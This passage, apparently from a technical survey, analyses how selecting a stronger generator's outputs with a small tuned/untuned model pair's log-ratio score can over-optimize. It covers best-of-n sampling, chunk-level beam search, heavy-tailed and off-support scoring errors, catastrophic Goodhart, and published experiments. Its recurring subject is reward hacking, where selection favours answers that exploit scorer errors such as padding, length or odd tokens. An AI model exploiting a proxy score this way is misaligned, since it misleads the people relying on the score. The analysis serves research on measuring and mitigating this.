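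*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The winning sample's score is a poor guide to its quality, but if the errors are independent and normal, the gain from selection is still positive for any t and keeps growing slowly with n.

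It can turn negative if the errors depend on quality. If q and e have a covariance of c, the gain becomes

mₙ · (s² + c) / √(s² + t² + 2c)

If quality has standard deviation s = 1, error has standard deviation t = 3, and their correlation is −0.5, then their covariance c is −1.5, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers lowers quality by 0.33 on average. Such a correlation could arise if the pair gives higher scores to padded answers and the padding makes them worse.

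### Candidates with unequal errors

The formula uses the same t for every candidate, but t probably varies when some of the text is off-support. For example, fifteen of a generator's 16 answers may be in plain prose similar to both small models' training data, while the other uses notation that appears in neither model's training data. Suppose all 16 have the same average quality, with s = 1, and t is 1 for the fifteen and 5 for the other.

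The odd candidate wins about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if all errors were equal. When it wins, its score averages 5.7 but its quality only 0.22. The average gain over all prompts falls from 1.25 to 0.93. Since the pair cannot judge the odd candidate, discarding it without scoring it would raise the average gain to 1.23 in this example.

That advice fails if the odd candidate is often the best one, as it may be with a strong generator. Even if its quality is higher than the others' by 1 on average, its chance of being selected rises only to 39 per cent. The pair's score contains too little information about this candidate to reliably pick or reject it.

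If t were known for each candidate, the best rule in the equal-quality case would be to multiply each score by s²/(s² + t²) before ranking. This would divide the odd candidate's score by 26 and the others' by 2, so neither a high nor a low score on unfamiliar text would count for much. Nobody knows t for a single response. The share of low-probability tokens, suggested earlier as a warning sign, is a rough substitute that would need checking against gold scores.

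Selection can stop improving quality when mediocre responses have the largest errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But a mediocre response needs an error of at least 4.5 standard deviations to score 10, whereas any other response needs a quality 10 standard deviations above the mean. Under hard selection, nearly all winners are mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the winner's quality as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the noisy responses need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Their conclusion that quality stops rising is still correct.

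### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When terms drawn from such a distribution add up to a very high total, it is usually because one term is extreme, whereas with normally distributed terms it is usually because several are moderately large.

Kwa and colleagues consider responses whose score exceeds a threshold, assuming that quality and error are independent. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of these responses returns to the generator's own average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. They also prove that average quality instead grows without limit if quality has no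 upper limit and the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

A few rare, very large errors produce a similar effect at realistic values of n. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 has an error large enough to beat any ordinary candidate, that these errors vary so widely in size that quality hardly affects which of them wins, and that these candidates are of average quality. All other candidates have s = t = 1. The gain is then about 0.99ⁿ times its usual value, since selection works only when no such candidate is present:

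| Candidates | Gain without rare errors | Gain with rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.15 |

A developer who tests the pair with four candidates per prompt would see almost nothing wrong. A single token could cause a scoring error, like the earlier token that scored 10.8 nats because the untuned model gave it only the small probability that smoothing assigns.

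For text that the untuned model writes itself, large positive scores are provably rare. Averaging exp(score) over the untuned model's responses gives

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = 1

By Markov's inequality, the chance of a score of at least a nats is then at most e⁻ᵃ, so a score of 10.8 nats or more has a probability of at most 1 in 49,000. For another generator, the bound is multiplied by C, the largest ratio between the probability that generator gives a response and the probability the untuned model gives it. If the generator can make a response e³⁰ times as probable as the untuned model does, which takes only 0.1 nats per token over 300 tokens, the bound exceeds 1 for scores below 30 nats and so doesn't limit how often they occur. The scores may still have a light tail, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

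Kwa and colleagues examined the reward distributions of two explicit reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, but Starling's on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with the highest possible reward. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats, so using it in 1 per cent of responses would increase the divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They call this evidence for light-tailed errors suggestive, since light-tailed rewards do not strictly imply them. No comparable measurement of log-ratio scores on a strong generator's text appears to exist.

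### Divergence from the generator

Best-of-n sampling stays close to the generator, and it is easy to calculate how close. Replace each response's score by its rank u among all the responses the generator could write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For a single draw, u is uniform. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence of the selected responses from the generator is

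∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the generator is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie, and at most that otherwise. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Best-of-n sampling also makes no response more than n times as probable as it was under the generator.

These are small numbers, but they measure distance from the wrong model. Write b for the distribution of selected responses and g for the generator. The divergence from the untuned model is

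KL(b ‖ π_ref) = KL(b ‖ g) + E_b[log g − log π_ref]

With 16 candidates, the first term on the right is at most 1.84 nats. The second term is the gap between the generator and the untuned model on the selected text, which may be 30 nats or more for a long response. Setting n to 1 removes the first term but leaves the text just as unfamiliar to the pair. A small n therefore limits how strongly selection favours the pair's errors without making those errors smaller.

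Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score even when its divergence from the generator is arbitrarily small. For example, suppose the probability of a score above x is x⁻³ for large x. Scores above 10,000 then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 0.001 increases the average score by about 15 but produces a divergence of only 0.02 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need around a billion candidates to do this, because it can multiply a probability by at most n. Training a larger model on the score has no such limit.

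### Chunk-level beam search

Zhou and colleagues apply selection many times within one response. Their chunk-level beam search has three settings: the beam width W is the number of partial responses it keeps, K is the number of successors it samples from each, and L is the length of a chunk in tokens. It works as follows:

1. Start with W copies of the empty response.
2. From each partial response, let the generator sample K continuations of L tokens. A response that has already ended stays as it is.
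3. Score all WK extended responses with the pair, from the first token of the response to the last token so far.
4. Keep the W with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all W responses have ended, then return the one with the highest score.

This search is the same as best-of-n sampling when W = 1, K = n and chunks have unlimited length. It is ordinary beam search over tokens when each chunk is one token and every token in the vocabulary is a successor. Zhou and colleagues use settings between these extremes. Sampling only a few successors from the generator keeps the text close to what the generator would write and doesn't require its probabilities.

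Repeated pruning selects far more strongly than one choice at the end. For example, a search might build a 300-token response in chunks of 30 tokens, with 16 successors and a beam width of 1. The generator writes 4,800 tokens, the same as for 16 complete responses, but the search makes ten choices instead of one. Each choice can add up to 1.84 nats of divergence, for a total of up to 18.4. Best-of-n sampling would need about 250 million complete responses to diverge that much. With chunks of 5 tokens, the search makes 60 choices and the limit rises to 110 nats.

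If errors are normally distributed, this extra selection is useful. If quality and error each build up evenly and independently over the ten chunks, each choice gains 1/√10 as much as choosing among 16 complete responses, and the ten choices together gain √10, or 3.2, times as much. With s = 1 and t = 3, the quality of the result rises from 0.56 to 1.77. The error in its score grows by the same factor, from 5.0 to 15.9, so the score becomes an even worse estimate of the response's quality.

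A large error on a single token does more damage in a search than in best-of-n sampling, because the search cannot return to partial responses it has discarded. Suppose the beam holds four partial responses, each with four successors (W = K = 4), and one partial response contains the token that scores 10.8 nats. All four of its successors keep those nats in their scores. Unless another branch makes up the difference within one chunk, these four fill the beam, and every later candidate has the same opening. In best-of-n sampling, a response with such a token is compared with other finished responses, which have hundreds more tokens in which to make up the difference.

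Zhou and colleagues warn that comparing more candidates at each step (a larger WK) and using shorter chunks (a smaller L) can lead to over-optimization, where selecting too hard on the small models' score makes the gold score level off or fall. They tested these settings with a tuned GPT-2 pair, using a separate reward model for the gold score. For positive film reviews, keeping one partial response with 16 successors worked best, and short chunks helped. For summaries, keeping eight partial responses with two successors each and using chunks of intermediate length worked best. They suggest that an unfinished review's score predicts its final reward more reliably than an unfinished summary's does, and that keeping more partial summaries avoids local optima. Selection of scoring errors could also explain some of this pattern, and these experiments do not separate the two explanations.

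### The score of a partial response as a value

Pruning after every chunk requires a score that predicts how a response will turn out. By the earlier derivation, β times the score of a partial response equals its value V minus the value of the prompt alone. Zhou and colleagues use this identity to argue that the usual objection to beam search, that it is short-sighted, is weaker here.

The identity assumes that the tuned model is optimal for the raters' reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove in *From r to Q* that every language model is optimal for some reward function, but they note that this function "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The identity therefore holds for any text, and the score is always a value under that reward function. For off-support text, though, the function may have little to do with the raters' preferences.

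Even correct values can mislead a search, because they assume that the small model will finish the response. Suppose a generator can begin a proof by contradiction or by checking cases. The small model would finish the proof correctly 5 per cent of the time by contradiction and 30 per cent of the time by checking cases. The generator would succeed 90 per cent of the time by contradiction and 40 per cent by checking cases. The small model's correct values would be higher for checking cases, so the search would discard the opening that the generator is more likely to finish correctly. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it scores only complete responses.

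On familiar text, token scores can locate errors well. Rafailov and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, then scored two summaries of a post about a job offer, one accurate and one with a false salary of 250,000 and a false job title. The tuned model gave the false details low scores and scored the other tokens much as it did in the accurate summary, so the first mistake did not distort the scores of later text. This is one example, on the kind of text used for tuning, and the researchers call the evidence qualitative.

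### Over-optimization curves

An over-optimization curve plots the gold score against the strength of selection on a proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) made such curves well known. Kwa and colleagues describe it as showing that quality fell as optimization against small reward models increased. They find this hard to reconcile with their own results, which imply that light-tailed errors should not make quality fall if they are independent of it. Their preferred explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because text that exploits a reward model's errors may have features that people dislike.

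Rafailov and colleagues found a similar curve with a preference-tuned model. They ran beam search on the tuned Pythia and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the preferred ones for 256 held-out posts. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. With more beams the win rate fell, even though the summaries grew longer and GPT-4 usually rates longer summaries higher.

That search maximised the tuned model's log-probability without subtracting the untuned model's. Rafailov and colleagues derive that this is the same as maximising the implicit reward minus a penalty for moving away from the untuned model. The curve therefore turned down even in a favourable setting, where the search included this penalty, the text was familiar and there was no third model. In V-STaR, an earlier method, one model writes several solutions and a preference-tuned model only ranks them.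 Rafailov and colleagues suspect that this prevents some reward hacking, because the search can choose only from what the other model writes. A pair that ranks a strong generator's finished answers has the same protection.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n sampling and several related methods, the average true reward either always moves in one direction as selection strengthens or changes direction exactly once. The curve can therefore take four shapes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. They call the turning point in the second case the hacking threshold, and it would be easy to find because the curve has only one peak.

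The theorem seems to need a further condition. It covers any bounded true reward, but suppose a response whose score has rank u has an average true reward of u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰. Integrating against n·uⁿ⁻¹ gives

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + ½ · n/(n + 100)

This rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 around n = 50 and climbs back to 0.46 at n = 1,000. The claim does hold if the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the score increases. That is plausible when a pair has one source of error, but a pair with several may have a more complicated curve, so a test at two or three values of n could miss a change in direction.

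### Coverage and the number of candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss from best-of-n sampling by two terms that move in opposite directions. They compare the method with an ideal model π that writes very good responses, and define its coverage coefficient as

C = E_π[π(y | x)/g(y | x)]

If the ideal model always gives a correct answer, and the generator does so with probability p, C is 1/p when the two write the correct answers in the same proportions. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. For large enough n, the expected shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

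C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first part falls as n grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. The second part grows because a larger set is also more likely to include a candidate with a large error. As a rough illustration, if we ignore the constant and the logarithm and take C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.03 for 10 candidates, 0.19 for 160 and 1.00 for 10,000.

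This is a worst-case bound. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall grows like ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, but many real problems are milder. They also measure ε on text from the generator itself. Developers usually keep this error small by training a reward model on the same generator's responses, but a pair tuned on other text hasn't been trained this way. A stronger generator is more likely to write a good response, which lowers C. But its text may also be harder for the pair to judge, which raises ε, so the bound does not always favour the stronger generator.

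Huang and colleagues tested four explicit reward models on questions with known answers. Phi-3-Mini generated the responses, and best-of-n sampling chose among 8,192 of them. The figures below show the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single response, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH (harder problems). The "Pessimism" columns are for their own method, described below.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
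|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Only the weakest reward model lowered GSM8K accuracy below that of a single response. A reasonably accurate scorer can help greatly even with thousands of candidates. Zhou and colleagues used only 4 to 16 complete responses, which makes such a drop less likely, although their search selects more strongly than a simple choice among that many responses would.

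### Weaker and more cautious selection

The simplest remedy is a smaller n, but it also reduces the chance of drawing a good response. The best n depends on C and ε, which may differ from prompt to prompt, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know in advance. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm sets n or a similar parameter from examples with both proxy and true scores, so a developer needs true scores for responses from the generator in question.

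Soft best-of-n sampling picks one of n candidates at random, with the probability of candidate i proportional to exp(λ · scoreᵢ). As λ approaches zero, the choice becomes uniformly random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. Lowering λ weakens both good and bad distinctions between candidates. For example, if three candidates score 2, 3 and 10.8 nats, the method picks the last one more than 99.9 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 53 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1. But with λ = 0.1, it is also only 1.1 times as likely to pick the candidate with 3 nats as the one with 2.

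Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws the number of candidates for each prompt at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. For uniformly distributed scores, its divergence from the generator is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to achieve the same average score. This makes selection more efficient, but it still selects for the small models' score.

The method of Huang and colleagues, inference-time pessimism, gives each response a weight that rises in a straight line with its score:

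weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

Here β sets the degree of caution and λ is a cut-off, unrelated to the λ of soft selection. The algorithm first sets λ so that the weights of the sampled responses average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops at the first acceptance. Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so in the long run the best-scoring response is chosen three quarters of the time and the next best a quarter. With β = 0.4, the best-scoring response's share drops to 53 per cent and all four responses have some chance of being chosen.

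These weights are the exact optimum when the penalty for moving away from the generator's distribution is the χ² divergence, an average of squared probability ratios. A large penalty prevents the method from putting most of the weight on a few rare responses, where a large error would do the most harm. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the expected shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, and that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Once β is set, the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. In the experiments above, pessimism usually matched or beat best-of-n sampling, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case while keeping n fixed at 8,192.

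The guarantee requires rewards in a known range, so a designer using this method with a pair would have to rescale or clip the log-ratio scores. The method also gives responses with the same score the same weight, so the odd candidate with t = 5 would count as much as a familiar one with that score. Lowering the weight of improbable responses would correct this but, like the penalty discussed earlier, would lose some of the generator's best answers. Judging whether that loss is worthwhile requires gold scores for enough improbable responses to see how often their high scores are deserved.

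## What experiments with stronger generators have found

Most experiments with small pairs measure whether selection improves a generator's answers, and few measure the scoring errors themselves. The result depends on how much stronger the generator is than the pair, how far its text differs from the pair's tuning data, how strongly the method selects for high scores, and who or what judges the answers. Published experiments often differ in several of these conditions, so equal gains in two experiments may not mean the same thing.

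### GPT-2 pairs and a known reward

Zhou and colleagues began with two tasks in which they chose the gold score themselves. For film reviews, the score was log p(positive) − log p(negative) from a sentiment classifier. For summaries of Reddit posts, it came from a reward model that they trained on human comparisons, starting from Llama-2-7b. Validation accuracy was 92.8 per cent for the classifier and 73.6 per cent for the reward model.

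These gold scores then replaced human raters. For each pair of responses, the software drew a winner at random, with the probability the Bradley–Terry model gives for their difference in gold score. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 on all the responses to get the untuned model, then applied DPO to get the tuned one. They used this pair of models on four generators without instruction tuning, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to Llama-3-8B, with 1,000 test prompts.

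On summaries, chunk-level beam search gave higher gold scores than best-of-16 and nearly matched direct preference tuning of the larger models. All the generators except GPT-2 Large already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2, so the pair improved models better than itself. On reviews, the search came second to emulated fine-tuning where that method could be used. Emulated fine-tuning requires the generator and the pair to share a vocabulary, because it adds a multiple of the pair's log-ratio to the generator's log-probability for every possible next token. It also had an advantage in this comparison, because Zhou and colleagues reported its best result from five multiples but used one fixed setting for the search.

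Llama-3-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and is much more capable, but the text it wrote for these tasks was probably fairly close to the pair's training data. The pair was trained on reviews and summaries of the same kind, and neither task gives a strong model much room for unfamiliar arguments or notation.

The gold score for reviews also measures only sentiment. One test review began "While I don't consider myself". GPT-2 Large, guided by the pair, continued with praise for a show that "has its own unique style and style of storytelling that works". The text is clumsy and no longer about a film, but its gold score was 5.19, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary sample. The search succeeded at the task Zhou and colleagues set, but a reader looking for a good review might well disagree with the score.

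### Ready-made pairs and larger chat models

For general instructions, Zhou and colleagues used their two ready-made seven-billion-parameter pairs. The Zephyr pair consists of zephyr-7b-beta and the Mistral model from which its preference tuning started, and the Tulu pair consists of tulu-2-dpo-7b and tulu-2-7b. The generators answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own. These are the length-controlled win rates, in per cent:

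| Generator | Candidates | No pair | Zephyr, best-of-n | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-n | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 16 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 4 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

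The search raised the win rate in all ten combinations, by 2.9 to 4.7 points, and best-of-n raised it in nine. The tuned models' own win rates were only 13.2 per cent for Zephyr and 9.5 per cent for Tulu, so both pairs improved the output of generators that write much better than the tuned models do.

A tuned model's own win rate is a poor guide to how useful its pair will be. Preference tuning raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate only from 9.0 to 9.5 per cent, yet the Tulu pair produced a larger gain than the Zephyr pair in the search with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In best-of-n sampling, the Zephyr pair did better with all five generators.

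Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary beam search without a pair, looking for the generator's own most probable answer. This changed the four Llama models' length-controlled rates by between −1.0 and +0.5 points, so the pair's score does seem to matter. Emulated fine-tuning with the Zephyr pair slightly lowered the rates of the two Llama-2 models, to 9.1 and 15.5 per cent, even with the best of four multiples. That method applies the log-ratio to every token in the vocabulary, while best-of-n sampling and the pair-guided search apply it only to text the generator has already written. The result fits the concern about ratios in the tail, although the experiment does not isolate their effect.

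Zhou and colleagues report each win rate as a single figure. If every comparison were a clear win or loss, a rate of 34 per cent over 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two independent rates would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The error in the difference is probably smaller here because both rates use the same prompts. The gain of 3.5 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct is therefore suggestive on its own. The ten gains together are better evidence, though they share the same prompts, judge and starting answers.

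### Does the gain shrink as the generator gets stronger?

The experiment holds each pair fixed while the generator changes, but the number of candidates also changes, from 16 for the smaller generators to 4 for the larger ones. It is fairer to compare Llama-2-7b-chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Llama-2-70b-chat with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, because the number of candidates is the same within each comparison.

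Points of win rate are a poor unit for this. The same improvement moves a rate near 34 per cent further than one near 10 per cent, because the S-shaped curve is steeper there. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a win rate p, correct for this. On that scale, the gains from Zhou and colleagues' figures are:

| | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-70b-chat | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
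| Zephyr, best-of-n | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Zephyr, search | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Tulu, best-of-n | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Tulu, search | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 16 candidates, all four gains are smaller for the stronger generator, but with 4 there is no clear difference. This would be expected if a stronger generator's text were harder to score and more candidates exposed the scoring errors, but there are other explanations. The pairs share a vocabulary with the Llama-2 models but not with the Llama-3 models. Zhou and colleagues also sampled from the Llama-3 models at a lower temperature, which tends to make the candidates more alike and leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

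No experiment discussed here varies only the generator's strength while holding the pair, prompts, number of candidates, sampling settings and judge fixed. The studies also report the generators' names and sizes but not the probability of the generated text under the small models, so it is unclear how much of that text was off-support.

### When the judges disagree

Selection failed in only one combination, best-of-16 with the Tulu pair on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate fell from 22.9 to 22.4 per cent, and the raw win rate stayed at about 22.5 per cent. But when Zhou and colleagues scored the answers with two outside reward models, the selected answers had higher average scores under both. The average rose from 2.68 to 3.04 under UltraRM-13b and from −5.16 to −5.02 under Starling-RM-34B.

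A fall of half a point is well within the noise, so the safer conclusion is that the answers improved by the reward models' scores but not by GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Perhaps the pair and the reward models both favor some surface cue that has less effect on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. The answers may also have improved, but too little to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own. The disagreement can run the other way. Best-of-4 with the Zephyr pair raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 2.2 points, while its average score under Starling stayed at −4.67 or −4.68.

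Controlling for answer length shrank the gain for one generator and enlarged it for another. When the Zephyr pair guided the search with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the raw win rate rose by 6.3 points and the length-controlled rate by 3.5, which suggests that some of the raw gain came from longer answers. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the raw rate rose by 2.0 points and the controlled rate by 4.1. Part of that reversal arises because the raw rate started lower than the controlled rate, at 10.6 per cent, where the same change in log-odds adds fewer points. But the controlled rate rose more even in log-odds. The same pair seems to have scored longer answers higher for one generator and not for the other, which the average-score identity allows. The search also used chunks of 100 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and 30 for the Llama models, so the generator may not be the only cause of the difference.

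### Accuracy on text from other models

A test without selection shows more directly how well a pair ranks unfamiliar text. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same starting points (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), using preferences from UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena votes. They tested each model on held-out comparisons from its own training set and on five other datasets.

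On familiar data, the implicit and explicit models did equally well, averaging 76.7 and 76.6 per cent over the nine combinations. On the other datasets, they averaged 63.5 and 66.3 per cent. Lin and colleagues put the implicit models' mean disadvantage on unfamiliar data at 3 per cent and the largest at 7. Both kinds differed much more between familiar and unfamiliar data, where the average fell by 13 points for the implicit models and 10 for the explicit ones. Some of this drop may not be due to unfamiliarity, since some test sets may contain closer comparisons or noisier labels.

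A difference of 3 points in accuracy matters more for selection than it may seem. In the earlier model with normally distributed quality and error, let ρ = s/√(s² + t²), which is the correlation between score and quality. For two randomly drawn candidates, the chance of a correct ranking is

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

and the gain from best-of-n sampling is mₙ · s · ρ, or ρ times the gain from a perfect score. An accuracy of 63.5 per cent corresponds to ρ = 0.41 and one of 66.3 per cent to ρ = 0.49, so the explicit model would gain about a fifth more. The conversion is rough, because the comparisons in a benchmark are not random draws from one generator.

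Lin and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which only the responses changed. Gemma-2B models trained on UltraFeedback judged new answers to its prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B with further preference tuning wrote the answers, and GPT-4 labelled the better one in each comparison. The implicit model was again less accurate than the explicit one.

This test resembles using a small pair to score a larger generator's text, without the complication of selection. But UltraFeedback already contains answers from many good models, so the pair had learned from text better than its own. GPT-4 also labeled both the training and test data, so a model could do well by learning the styles GPT-4 prefers.

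The tuning data may matter as much as the generator's strength. One of Lin and colleagues' test sets was Nectar, whose answers come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several smaller models. When they trained Gemma-2B on Chatbot Arena votes, the implicit model ranked these answers correctly 68.8 per cent of the time and the explicit model 67.8 per cent. When they trained the same small model on Anthropic's dialogues instead, the implicit model ranked the same answers correctly 64.0 per cent of the time and the explicit model 68.9 per cent.

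### A benchmark with text from 2025 models

RMGAP is the only test here with generators from 2025. Its seven generators include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhou and Li used it to test whether reward models can match a response to the style that a prompt calls for. Besides the Tulu 3 pair described earlier, they tested Zephyr-7B-Beta as an implicit reward model. Zephyr-7B-Beta is the tuned model in the Zephyr pair that improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It ranked 54.5 per cent of comparisons correctly and picked the best of four responses 29.9 per cent of the time. Both scores are slightly below those of the Tulu 3 pair and only a little above chance.

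The two results do not contradict each other. Zhou and Li kept only responses of good quality and, for mathematics and code, only correct ones, so the candidates differed only in how well their style fit the prompt. A pair could raise a win rate on AlpacaEval by rejecting poor answers and still fail this test. Despite the low accuracies, the pair may still be able to distinguish a strong model's good answers from its bad ones. Nobody seems to have used either pair's score to select among the candidates and then judged the quality of the selected responses, as a test of best-of-n sampling would require.

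Some of the difficulty may come from the benchmark. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the instances by hand. One explicit model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored exactly at chance and gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Its output was close to random, which may indicate a fault in how Zhou and Li ran it. The earlier comparison between the two Tulu 3 models, which favoured the explicit one, is more trustworthy.

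### The gap between the two small models

The tuned and untuned models in a pair also differ in strength. Xu and colleagues formed 221 pairs, 121 from Mistral-7B models and 100 from Llama-8B models, covering many kinds of preference tuning. They measured the gap within each pair by the difference in score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, and measured each pair's accuracy on the 2,850 comparisons in RewardBench.

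When the two models had nearly the same Arena-Hard score, accuracy was close to 50 per cent, and it tended to rise as the gap between their scores widened. Two methods may produce models with equal scores but different habits, and the ratio then reflects those habits rather than which answer is better.

Xu and colleagues recommend using an untuned model with no preference training, such as the original base model, as the denominator. Their evidence comes partly from models trained with several rounds of DPO. In theory, the right denominator for these is the model from the previous round, but the base model worked better. The models from the last two Mistral rounds scored 15.5 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, so the theoretically correct pair differed little in strength, and its ratio reflected only what the model had learned in the final round.

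For a pair with a single round of tuning, the matched denominator may still be better. Xu and colleagues' main pair, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO over the imitation-trained OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, scored 77.2 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 71.9 per cent when they used the base model as the denominator. A wide gap is therefore useful only if the models differ mostly in quality.

The same pair was sensitive to its instructions. Adding the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" before each prompt raised accuracy on mathematics and code from 73.8 to 87.8 per cent, while replacing that sentence with a version containing four safety rules lowered it to 77.6. The models and solutions stayed the same, so many rankings changed for reasons unrelated to correctness. The ratio still contained information that was missing from the tuned model's written judgements. When Xu and colleagues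 asked that model to judge the responses in words, its accuracy was 50.0 per cent.

### Labelling answers for further training

Xu and colleagues then used their pairs to label data for a slightly larger generator. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen example. They drew the rejected example at random from the rest and trained the generator on these comparisons with SimPO, a preference-tuning method that needs no untuned model. The win rates below are in per cent, and the first column of figures is the scorer's accuracy on RewardBench:

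| Scorer | RewardBench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Average length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 | 22.3 |
| Imitation-trained over base | 67.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 1,720 | 23.5 |
| Main pair | 77.2 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 2,008 | 34.6 |
| Main pair, safety prompt | 82.5 | 30.0 | 44.7 | 2,850 | 39.4 |
| Main pair, prompt chosen by subject | 82.6 | 40.7 | 46.1 | 2,229 | 37.4 |
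| ArmoRM (explicit) | 90.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 1,651 | 30.6 |

A pair of seven-billion-parameter models can supply useful labels for this generator, but the pair's accuracy on a fixed benchmark did not predict the trained model's performance well. The safety prompt raised the pair's RewardBench accuracy by 5.3 points but lowered the trained model's length-controlled win rate by 9.9 points. The pair without preference tuning ranked two thirds of the benchmark correctly but produced almost no improvement in the trained model.

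Whether the pair or the explicit model looks better depends on the judge. ArmoRM, the explicit model, led by 14.5 points on the length-controlled measure but trailed the best version of the pair by 8.8 on Arena-Hard. The model with the longest answers won on Arena-Hard, where the figures are raw win rates without length control.

The safety version's answers grew by half despite Xu and colleagues' length threshold. A threshold still allows length differences below it, and a model can learn habits in training that lengthen its answers, such as adding explanations. Xu and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each scorer, so the scorer may not account for the whole difference.

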